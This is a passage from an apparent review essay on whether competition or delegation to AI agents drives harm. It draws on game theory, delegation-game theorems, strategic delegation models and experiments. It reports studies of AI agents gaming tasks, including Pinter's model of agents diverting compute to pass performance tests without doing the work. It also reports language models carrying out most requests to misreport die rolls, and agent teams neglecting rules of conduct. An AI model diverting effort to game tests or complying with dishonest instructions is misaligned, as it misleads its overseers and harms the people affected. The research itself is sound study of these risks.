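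The model shows that a dangerous race can arise without malice or a mistake about the odds, and that a careful team may achieve very little if it is the only careful one. The percentages mean little because they depend on assumptions that no one has shown to be true of AI development: there is one prize and one round, precautions trade against speed at a fixed rate, and complete precautions remove all danger. A later section covers experiments on whether people behave this way when they play such games.

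### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

States often fear each other even when they aren't competing for any prize. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a founding text in international relations, starts from the fact that no authority above states can make and enforce law. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but a state that arms for its own protection usually can't avoid making others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough to do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

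Jervis analysed such situations with two games. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. In the table, A and B are two states, higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

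| | Stag hunt: B holds back | Stag hunt: B arms | Prisoner's dilemma: B holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: B arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Jervis used the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but if we treat them as amounts, we can calculate how much trust each game requires. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the stag hunt, A expects 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from arming, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. A and B want the same outcome and can miss it only through doubt, so anything that raises p far enough solves the problem. Jervis mentions inspections and breaking a large deal into small steps, so that a betrayal at any one step does little damage. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy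 that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States, which left the Americans no reason to strike first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 1 + 2p from holding back and 2 + 2p from arming, where p is the probability that B holds back. Arming is better by 1 whatever the value of p, so A would arm even if it were certain that B would not. A penalty of 2 for arming would change A's choice, provided that somebody can detect the arming and impose the penalty. Jervis notes that if the game goes on indefinitely, the players can treat it much like a stag hunt, since a state that cheats today gives up the benefits of cooperation later. The other player then imposes the punishment, so the enforcer need not be a world government.

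How badly A fares when caught unprepared also matters. If A's result from holding back while B arms falls from 1 to −5, holding back in the stag hunt makes sense only when p is above seven eighths. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve without food today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions.

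If both sides regard mutual arming as the worst outcome, they are playing the game theorists call Chicken, in which a state that expects its rival to keep arming does better to yield. Two governments that believed an AI race would probably kill everyone would be in this position. Each would have a reason to stop, but also a reason to convince the other that it never would, so that the other yields.

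Which game describes AI development therefore depends on what the developers want. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper by a consultant, lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy" and argues that AI development meets them all. There must be many independent actors, their choices must harm others, each must always do better by defecting than by cooperating, everyone must be better off under joint restraint than under joint defection, and enforcement must be difficult. But the third condition is what makes a situation a prisoner's dilemma, so most of the conclusion is already in that premise. A developer who would prefer to slow down if the others did does not meet it. Dasdan says Jervis's security dilemma also meets this condition, but Jervis began with the stag hunt, which does not.

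Beliefs can also keep states from reaching an outcome they would all prefer. A British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, and it recommended building. As Jervis points out, it left out the possibility that neither would build. Before the First World War, most decision makers believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, and Jervis thinks that if they had known, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. According to AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an unsubstantiated story about an AI arms race is now used to justify fielding military systems that would not meet older safety standards. If that is correct, the incentive account also has to cover harm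 from imagined incentives.

Reassurance can also be dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s mistook Hitler for an insecure neighbour with limited grievances that they could satisfy, partly because of their views about how the First World War had begun. Jervis says their policy helped to destroy Europe. A government that assumes its rival has stag hunt preferences, when the rival actually has prisoner's dilemma preferences, will offer trust where it needs enforcement.

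### AI changes the incentives, and incentives change AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes the pressures on decision makers and how existing pressures shape AI. Their example of AI that lets one state track another's missile submarines illustrates the first question.

In stag hunt terms, being caught unprepared becomes much worse for the exposed state, so it needs far more confidence in its rival before it can safely wait out a crisis. This is true even if the rival has no plan to attack.

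No one in this story has handed a decision about war to a machine. Somebody did delegate the task of searching sensor data for submarines, as an advocate of the delegation account could point out, but the system did that task as its principal wished. Better comprehension, instruction or control would only have made it better at finding submarines. The rival's fear does not require a working system, since a rumour that one exists could be enough, and the state that knows the truth has reasons to keep it secret. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is, so it shows that a harm of this kind is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is.

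Jervis recounts that when an earlier version of this problem arose in the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Their reason was that a state that can survive a first strike has less need to launch quickly. For the same reason, a government that learned to track its rival's submarines might gain from letting the rival hide them again. It would have to give up a military advantage and trust the rival not to exploit its new safety to act aggressively.

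Cyber operations raise a similar worry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that many analysts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. That would strengthen the existing pressure on states to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. In Jervis's analysis, several states can be secure at once when defence is easier than attack. When attack is easier, a state can't protect itself without threatening others, and it has to react to ambiguous signs because waiting for clear ones may be fatal.

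Incentives also shape how AI is built and used. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is Uber's self-driving car, whose engineers had switched off an emergency brake under career and market pressure. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such systems could cause accidents and expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by fighting at machine speed. If he meant what he said, he had the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and a country with those preferences will still build the weapons if it has enough doubt that its rivals will hold back. Dasdan reports that both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, while diplomats were discussing limits on such weapons. Reassurance is least likely to work during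 a war, so this example is weak evidence about competition in peacetime.

Within a country, legislatures and courts can change everyone's incentives at once, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. No such authority exists between countries, so a common rule needs agreement on what the problem is and where to draw the line, a technical way to check compliance, and enough political will to punish cheating.

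### Costs that fall on other people

Market incentives can also cause harm without any rivalry between firms. Suppose a month of testing would cost one of the lorry firms £3 million and prevent four serious crashes a year, each doing £2 million of damage. Testing would save society £8 million a year in damage. But if other road users suffer most of that damage and the firm and its customers lose only £1 million, the firm saves money by not testing. The rest of the damage is an externality. A monopolist facing the same figures would also skip the testing.

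Competition makes this worse in two ways. First, firms lose more by testing. A monopolist that tests for a month sells a month later, while a firm with nine rivals loses most of its customers. Second, competition removes the spare profit that a conscientious owner might have spent on testing anyway. If a court made every firm pay for all the damage its lorries did, an untested system would cost its maker £8 million a year more in compensation than a tested one. That would remove the externality and much of the advantage of being first, because rivals that skipped testing would have to recover the money from their customers.

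This remedy is limited because the threat of compensation cannot deter a firm from causing damage greater than everything it owns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, includes a comment from an anonymous participant who describes an almost total externality. The participant argues that developers could make trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but if that AI led to human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable. The participant expects developers to rush ahead and spend too little on safety as a result, and adds that every developer's employees are in danger from all the other developers. This is one person's reasoning, not a finding of the survey.

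The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It notes an argument that developers' incentives do not fit well with thorough risk management. It also reports that policymakers have limited information about how companies test and monitor their systems, and that there is little evidence on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Limited information affects markets too, because customers who cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one will not pay extra for the safe one, even when they would suffer the harm themselves.

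### When competition rewards safety

Competition does not always erode safety, and the incentive account should not claim that it does. Will Hunt's 2020 study of aviation, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, found little evidence of such erosion in that industry. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt interviewed practitioners and found something closer to a gentle race to the top. Airlines have very thin margins and a strong incentive to automate, yet the industry was using AI mostly for tasks such as route planning and predicting when parts would need maintenance, and not to control flight. Military aviation was even more conservative, which suggests that security competition does not always override caution.

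This is partly because failure is so expensive. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing faced large fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to its reputation. A crash also frightens passengers away from other airlines, so firms have a stake in their rivals' safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. The industry therefore discourages companies from competing on safety, and they share information about mistakes. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how people throughout American aviation can report problems anonymously and without punishment, so that analysts can look for the precursors of accidents. It puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

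Regulation deserves part of the credit for this. Regulators must certify an aircraft before anyone can sell it, so a manufacturer cannot reach the market first by skipping the tests. In the race model's terms, µ is high because shortcuts gain so little. The 737 MAX is also mixed evidence for market discipline, since the prospect of enormous losses did not prevent the crashes. Hunt's evidence supports the claim that competition and safety can coexist under strong rules, which is weaker than the claim that competition produces safety.

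Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes the stronger claim, though only in theory. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies lose reputation or face penalties for such errors, and each can pay for extra safety training. An agency that makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from its rivals.

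Under Tsoy's profit formula, if two agencies offer moderately interchangeable services and we ignore the fee for the language model, each earns 5.8 (in millions, say) when neither pays for extra training. If one pays 2.5 for it, that agency earns 6.1 after the expense and the other earns 5.1. If both pay, each earns 5.3. Each agency does better by paying, whatever the other does, though both would earn more if neither paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma that pushes the agencies towards safety and benefits their customers. An agreement not to pay for the training would make the chatbots worse.

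The company that supplies the language model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work helps every agency at once but the fees it can negotiate capture only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds much the same when the supplier is liable for accidents. The results cover ordinary errors such as unqualified advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. They also depend on harm costing the firms money. If a chatbot's errors hurt only people who never deal with the agency, the agency has no reason to pay for training.

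Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that races to the bottom on safety have been common, for instance in meatpacking and mining, because companies could leave others to bear the costs. The races ended when regulation, through inspections, liability or certification, made companies bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think AI needs exceptional measures, though their analysis excludes military AI.

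They accept the incentive account's diagnosis but disagree with it about how far the familiar remedy reaches. The remedy should work for the lorry makers, because their crashes are frequent, visible and easy to trace to a supplier, as long as the transport ministry has the staff to write and enforce a testing rule. Where buyers suffer from a bad product and soon notice, as the travel agencies' customers would, the market alone may prevent much of the harm. The remedy fails between governments that have no authority above them, and its absence matters most when being second looks disastrous, as it does to a state that fears for its nuclear forces. It is also doubtful for harms that arrive late or are too large for any company to pay for. Aviation became safe through a century of studying crashes, with regulators able to tighten the rules after each one, but the first serious accident with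 the technology Armstrong and colleagues modelled might leave nobody able to do that.

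## What happens when competitors choose how to delegate?

Hauliers that compete for customers may let software set their prices. If that goes badly, the cause could be the competition, the software, or the instructions that each haulier gave its software because of the competition. A few formal models can represent all three causes.

### Two cars, two passengers

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study several people, called principals, who each delegate a decision to one AI agent. Every possible outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. The agents' payoffs determine what happens, because only the agents act, and the principals' payoffs measure how good the result is for them. Control failures and cooperation failures can therefore occur separately. A control failure can come from poor alignment, when an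 agent's preferences differ from its principal's, or from poor capability, when the agent chooses badly. A cooperation failure can likewise come from poor alignment between the agents' preferences, or from the agents' poor capability to work together.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car's payoff is 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. Car 1's payoff comes first in the table.

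| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beach road, each would average 4. If each passenger's payoff is the same as their car's, neither passenger has any complaint against their own car, and the point each loses is purely a cooperation failure.

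Now suppose that the passenger in car 1 is on holiday and would rather see the sea. She gets 6 on the beach road and 2 on the motorway, with the same costs of congestion. The passengers now want different roads, and each could get 6. But car 1's payoffs still reward speed, so both cars take the motorway again. Car 1's passenger gets −1, and the other passenger gets only 3, although his car served him as well as it could. If car 1 had its passenger's preferences, it would take the beach road whatever car 2 did, and there would be no jam.

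At the opposite extreme, faithful agents reproduce their principals' conflict exactly. In one prisoner's dilemma, two firms get 99 each if both hold back and 1 each if both attack, while a firm that attacks alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 0. Agents that share their firms' preferences and make no mistakes will both attack, so each firm gets 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs, even when every principal has perfect control.

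They also prove that agents with almost identical preferences can lose almost everything. The traveller's dilemma, a game from economics, illustrates how. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number in points. If the numbers differ, the agent with the lower one gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. Both would get 100 by naming 100. But if one names 100, the other can get 101 by naming 99. Against 99, naming 98 gets 100, and the same reasoning applies at every number down to 2. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, which leaves each agent with 98 points fewer than if both had named 100.

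### How the losses add up

Sourbut and colleagues score each part of the problem from 0 to 1. The values below use the scaling from their experiments. The passengers' payoffs match the cars' except where the holidaymaker appears in the table.

| Measure | What it compares | Value for the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its principal's (1 if identical, 0 if opposite) | 1, or about 0.16 for car 1 with the holidaymaker |
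| Individual capability | An agent's payoff with the best it could get, given what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that pursues the group's average payoff | About 0.35 |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' average payoff with their worst equilibrium and their best possible average | 0 if both take the motorway, 1 if they take turns |

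Their main theorem puts a ceiling on what the principals lose, compared with the best average payoff they could have had:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(E − M) + (1 − CC)(B − E)] + R

The sum is the loss from misaligned agents. There are n principals, mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how distance between preferences is measured. Inside the square brackets, B is the agents' best possible average payoff, E is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and M is the lowest average payoff they could get if each makes the largest mistakes its capability allows. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. R is a remainder that is zero if the conversion rate is the same for every principal-agent pair.

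For the two cars with like-minded passengers, the sum is zero, nobody makes mistakes, and the ceiling is (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1, which equals the loss. With the holidaymaker, the ceiling is about 9.6, although those passengers could lose at most 5 on average, whichever routes the cars took. So the theorem is better for identifying which failures matter than for predicting how large the losses will be. Sourbut and colleagues found that the ceilings were looser in larger games.

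The product (1 − CC)(B − E) bears on the choice between the two accounts. When agents are faithful, the principals' rewards determine the gap between B and E, and the agents' inability to make and keep agreements determines how much of that gap they fail to close. Removing either factor removes the loss. An advocate of the incentive account would shrink the gap, say with a toll on the motorway, and an advocate of the delegation account would equip the cars to take turns. Sourbut and colleagues allow any means of cooperation, including commitments, communication, norms and institutions. Faithful agents that could make binding agreements might therefore escape a prisoner's dilemma that their principals could not.

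Another result is that some conflict remains whatever agents do. Each car would ideally have the motorway to itself, for a payoff of 6, but the best average payoff is 4. This gap disappears when everyone has the same preferences. Otherwise, someone has to accept less than their ideal.

Even if every agent has its own principal's preferences, and the agents are fully capable both alone and together, the principals may miss their best average result. Suppose two assistants negotiate a shared calendar and maximise the sum of their payoffs, but one assistant's payoffs happen to use a scale ten times larger. Its principal will get the good slots. Nobody could make one principal better off without hurting the other, but the assistants have divided the slots by an arbitrary difference in scale rather than by what is fair. The scale matters only because the assistants want different things. If their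 preferences were also identical, the theorem's upper bound on the principals' loss would be zero, so the principals would lose nothing.

Sourbut and colleagues simulated random games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' payoffs rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also tried to estimate the measures from records of play. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because agents with fixed abilities may never reach the better outcomes that would show what they are missing. To separate control failures from cooperation failures in a real accident, an investigator would need records of the agents working alone as well as together, which few accidents leave.

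### What competing owners tell their managers to do

A delegation game takes the agents' payoffs as given, but principals usually choose those payoffs, and may do so with a rival in mind. The economist John Vickers introduced this idea, now called strategic delegation, in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, then worked out what owners who care only about profit will pay their managers to pursue. The argument applies to any delegate that responds to its instructions, not only to human managers.

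Suppose two firms make the same product, the price is 40 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each owner first chooses a weight α, and the manager's pay rises with α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time.

If neither owner rewards sales, α is 1 and each manager maximises profit. Firm 1's profit is (30 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2, and the same holds for firm 2. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 10 units. The price is then 20, and each firm earns a profit of 10 on each of its 10 units, or 100 in total.

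Now let only owner 1 reward sales. Since revenue leaves out the cost of production, a manager with weight α behaves as if a unit cost 10α. A lower weight makes manager 1 produce more, and manager 2, who expects this, responds with (30 − q₁)/2. Owner 1 can therefore pick an output knowing what the rival will do. Firm 1's profit becomes

(30 − q₁ − (30 − q₁)/2)q₁ = (30 − q₁)q₁/2

which is highest at q₁ = 15. A weight of 0.25 produces that output, because a manager who acts as if units cost 2.5 and faces a rival output of 7.5 chooses (40 − 2.5 − 7.5)/2 = 15. The price is 17.5, so firm 1 earns 7.5 × 15 = 112.5 and firm 2 earns 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25.

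Owner 2 can do the same. If manager 2 acts on a unit cost of k, manager 2 responds to q₁ by producing (40 − k − q₁)/2. Firm 1's profit is then (10 + k/2 − q₁/2)q₁, which is highest at q₁ = 10 + k/2. If both managers act on the same k, each produces (40 − k)/3, which equals 10 + k/2 only when k = 4, a weight of 0.4. Each firm then makes 12 units, the price is 16, and each earns 6 × 12 = 72.

| Who rewards sales | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
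|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 10 and 10 | 20 | 100 and 100 |
| Owner 1 only | 15 and 7.5 | 17.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both owners | 12 and 12 | 16 | 72 and 72 |

An owner who stuck to profit while the rival used a weight of 0.4 would earn 64, so rewarding sales is better whatever the other does. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over how to reward their managers. Both managers did exactly what their contracts rewarded, and each owner chose the best contract available, yet each owner ended up 28 worse off than if neither had rewarded sales. Better comprehension, instruction or control would not have changed this, so delegates who do as they are told can still leave their principals worse off.

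The example also shows that such a loss is easy to misdiagnose. Each owner deliberately created a mismatch between the manager's choices and the owner's interest in profit, and would correct it only if the rival did too. Yet the mismatch would count as a control problem under the measure of individual alignment. Competition can produce delegates that look misaligned, and better tools for aligning them won't help while principals have a reason not to use them.

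Buyers are better off. Total output rises from 20 to 24 and the price falls from 20 to 16, so the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid rises from 200 to 288. That gain of 88 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 56. A competition authority would approve of this result, and whether there is any harm depends on whose losses one counts.

Delegation hurts buyers if the firms compete on price. Suppose they sell similar but not identical products, each unit still costs 10, and each firm sells 43 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. When both managers maximise profit, both charge 21 and each firm earns 11 × 22 = 242. In the equilibrium that Fershtman and Judd derive, each owner sets a weight of 1.15 on profit, which means a small penalty for sales. Both managers then charge 22, and each firm earns 12 × 21 = 252. The owners gain at the buyers' expense because a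 manager who is reluctant to cut prices encourages the rival to keep prices up as well. When the firms competed on quantity, the contracts rewarded sales instead, because an aggressive manager made the rival cut back.

Fershtman and Judd's argument applies only when a firm has a small number of rivals. A monopolist has no rivals to influence, so it tells its manager to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd prove that the weight on profit also approaches 1 when many firms compete on quantity. The managers must also know each other's contracts. If manager 2 could not learn that manager 1 was rewarded for sales, manager 2 would not cut output, and owner 1 would have no reason to offer the reward. Firms usually keep an AI agent's instructions private, which weakens the argument when it is applied to AI, although Fershtman and Judd expect managers who meet repeatedly to work out one another's incentives.

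The distortion also depends on managers having discretion. If demand and costs were known in advance, owner 1 could order an output of 10, and owner 2 could then do no better than order 10 as well, so both would earn 100. Owners give managers discretion because they can't foresee market conditions, and this lets a rival influence the managers' choices. Uncertainty can also limit the distortion, because owners stay closer to rewarding profit when the firms' costs are hard to predict and don't move together.

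### Agents that learn, misread or divert

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one agent, that only the agents act, and that they choose once. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers follow their incentives perfectly. Neither model includes people outside the game, such as road users hit by an untested lorry. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of economic questions about AI agents, still treated how market incentives affect the agents' design as an open question. Several papers have since relaxed one or another of these assumptions, mostly in theoretical work.

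A firm can now choose how its delegate learns. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two firms each choose how fast their pricing algorithm adjusts towards higher profit. In the paper's numerical example, both firms earn 8 if both prices are high and lose 1 if both are low, and a firm that undercuts alone earns 9 while its rival loses 3. The low price is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both algorithms are certain to reach it. A firm can still earn more with a slower algorithm than with the fastest one. Choosing the low price gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, so when one algorithm moves quickly towards the low price, the other speeds up too, and the period of high profits ends sooner. If both algorithms start with a 90% chance of setting the high price and the rival's speed is 1, the best speed is about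 0.91.

When undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival, the effect reverses. Faster is then always better, and if there is a top speed, both firms choose it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, whose model has two firms and two prices, warn regulators against relying on algorithms to reach competitive prices eventually, because firms may deliberately slow the process. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that the agents' prices range from near-monopoly levels to the competitive equilibrium, depending heavily on how firms configure them.

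A principal may also have reasons to mislead its own agent. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) examines when a principal benefits from describing its wishes honestly to an automated proxy. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at 100, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a bidding agent bids whatever value the advertiser reports. If the winner pays the highest rival bid, an honest report of 100 is best. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest report earns no profit because the advertiser pays the slot's full value. Reporting 50 wins half the time at a profit of 50, for an average profit of 25.

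Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by misreporting equals the gap between the agent's response to an honest report and the best response any report could produce. The gap is zero if the agent already does its best for its principal, but safety limits can create one. Suppose the agent may bid at most 40% of the reported value. An advertiser who wants a bid of 50 will then report 125, and the limit only produces a false report. A limit can avoid this by making a bid of 50 impossible whatever the advertiser reports, but that denies the advertiser the best outcome. When Dube imposed a limit of this kind on language models from five providers, honest reports left money unclaimed with every model. Principals can therefore choose to give faulty instructions, whereas the delegation account treats failed instruction as something they struggle with.

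In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from that task. Competition restrains diversion at first, because when agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers alongside them, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable.

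Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, and this weakens the restraint. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all output, a pound of profit counts as only 95p in the agent's objective, while the test score still counts in full. Useful work becomes less attractive, so agents divert more and the chance of disaster rises further. The same economy can then settle at a low or a high level of diversion. One firm hardly affects the risk, so each owner treats it as given, which makes it an externality as well as a control failure. In the basic version, under certain conditions, a small cut in everyone's AI capacity would make people better off. In an example with two industries, however, the market invests too little in one of them.

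Spending more on checking the agents doesn't necessarily help either. If every firm checks more, agents do more useful work, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the gain. Firms can still raise welfare if they shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking together. Pinter also put rough numbers on the model and found little diversion and a single equilibrium, but language models supplied those numbers as plausible values, so the results are weak evidence about real firms.

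Competitors might also share a delegate or use one that cannot change course. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) considers players who authorise one intermediary to act for all of them, and warns that infrastructure which improves matching and pricing can also make tacit coordination easier. Such coordination could help firms escape a price war at their customers' expense. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that handing a decision to a fixed agent can work as a commitment and increase cooperation, because nobody can abandon the plan in anger partway through. Commitment here reassures the other players, whereas the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model use it to pressure a rival into producing less.

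Competition can even repair a control failure. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user consults several AI providers, none of them perfectly aligned with her. If some weighted average of their objectives is within ε of hers, then in any equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with one perfectly aligned provider. Any provider could switch to advising her perfectly, and she could then ignore the rest. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each does at least as well as it would if she were perfectly advised. The same is then true of the weighted average of their objectives, which is close to her own.

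The proof requires a technical condition on how the providers' advice would affect Alice's choices, and a perfectly aligned adviser must be able to help her find her best action. The providers' biases must also cancel out. A provider that profits from unnecessary surgery could balance one that profits from avoiding necessary surgery, but if every provider gains when Alice keeps paying for advice, no weighted average removes the bias. Kim and colleagues found that language models often share mistakes. Their finding is about errors rather than objectives, but it is a reason not to assume that competing providers will be wrong in different directions.

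## What do experiments show when delegation or competition is changed?

Models like Fershtman and Judd's show what follows if people and agents behave as the theory assumes. Experiments can test whether they do, because researchers can change how people delegate without changing their rewards, or the reverse. Most experiments so far involve small sums of money or simulated workplaces, and few change only one thing.

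### The same reward, a different way to delegate

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave Americans recruited online a chance to cheat for a few cents. Each participant saw the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

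In the main experiment, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. Some delegators wrote a rule for each possible roll, some chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, and some set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set the dial. A second experiment let 801 people decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

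Full cheating paid an extra 25 cents in every group, so the money can't explain the differences between groups. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six" is plainly lying, but someone using the dial can ask for profit without explicitly telling the program to lie.

The figure for the dial probably overstates the dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose one of the seven positions, so about 14% of people setting the dial at random would have counted as honest. Someone who chose a middle position as a vague compromise counted as a partial cheat. The results held when the researchers changed the labels and when they measured the reported totals instead, but a middle position also raises the total. The drop from 95% to 75% is smaller but more convincing, since people who wrote rules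 had to spell out every false report.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. The AI agents complied more often than the human agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. When the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60% of such requests. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money.

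Köbis and colleagues also tried six ways of warning the models. An explicit ban on false reports, added to the end of the user's instructions, was the most effective. Under the other five warnings, cheating on the die rolls was still the most common response from every model except GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates describe, at most, the models available in 2025.

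The delegation account predicted that changing how people give instructions could change the harm even when rewards stay the same. But the vague instructions were convenient, much as false reports were for Dube's advertisers, because people who turned the dial towards profit got the money without having to ask for a lie. An advocate of the incentive account could reply that the discomfort of asking for a lie is itself a disincentive, and that the dial reduced it. That describes the result fairly, though nobody could have predicted the fall in honesty from the payments.

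Someone is also to blame for these harms. A person who asks for maximum profit when only false reports can produce it has a weak excuse, weaker than that of a firm that tells a pricing program to maximise revenue without knowing how the program will do it. Köbis and colleagues found that principals who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine.

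Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In the collective risk dilemma, each member of a group can keep their money, but everyone may lose out if the group contributes too little. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants who could secretly let a language model decide for them did so about 41% of the time. People who didn't know whether they faced a person or a model still made decisions that led to about the same payoffs as when they knew they faced a human (0.71 and 0.69 on the study's index). Delegation may do most damage when it lets people disown a choice they would be ashamed to make openly.

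### One agent or a team

The delegation account also predicts that adding AI systems increases harm, even when they don't compete. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested something close to this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, which worked as a consultancy proposing business solutions in some tasks and as a software team in others. The teams met the business goals better than the single agents did, but followed the models' rules of conduct less well.

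Shen and colleagues trace the difference to how the teams divided the work. An agent that handled one narrow piece of a problem tended to overlook ethical limits that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't. This resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, with software in place of officials. The difference remained when the researchers excluded cases in which an agent refused the task, so single agents' higher refusal rate does not fully explain it.

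The incentive account would not have predicted this, because the comparison changed the number of agents but not the reward for winning. It could still explain why a firm would use a team, since the team was better at making money. The result also doesn't show that teams must behave badly. A team with one agent responsible for checking the whole product might behave better than the teams Shen and colleagues studied.

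*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee that a larger group of them will be aligned. In one of its examples, language-model agents divided a market between them without being told to collude. The agents were competing sellers, so the example fits either failed delegation or competitive incentives.

### Training models to win

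El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. Given a real product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played 20 audience members, who each chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the message-writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, and in one version also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

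The table shows results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that a third language model judged to contain the harmful content.

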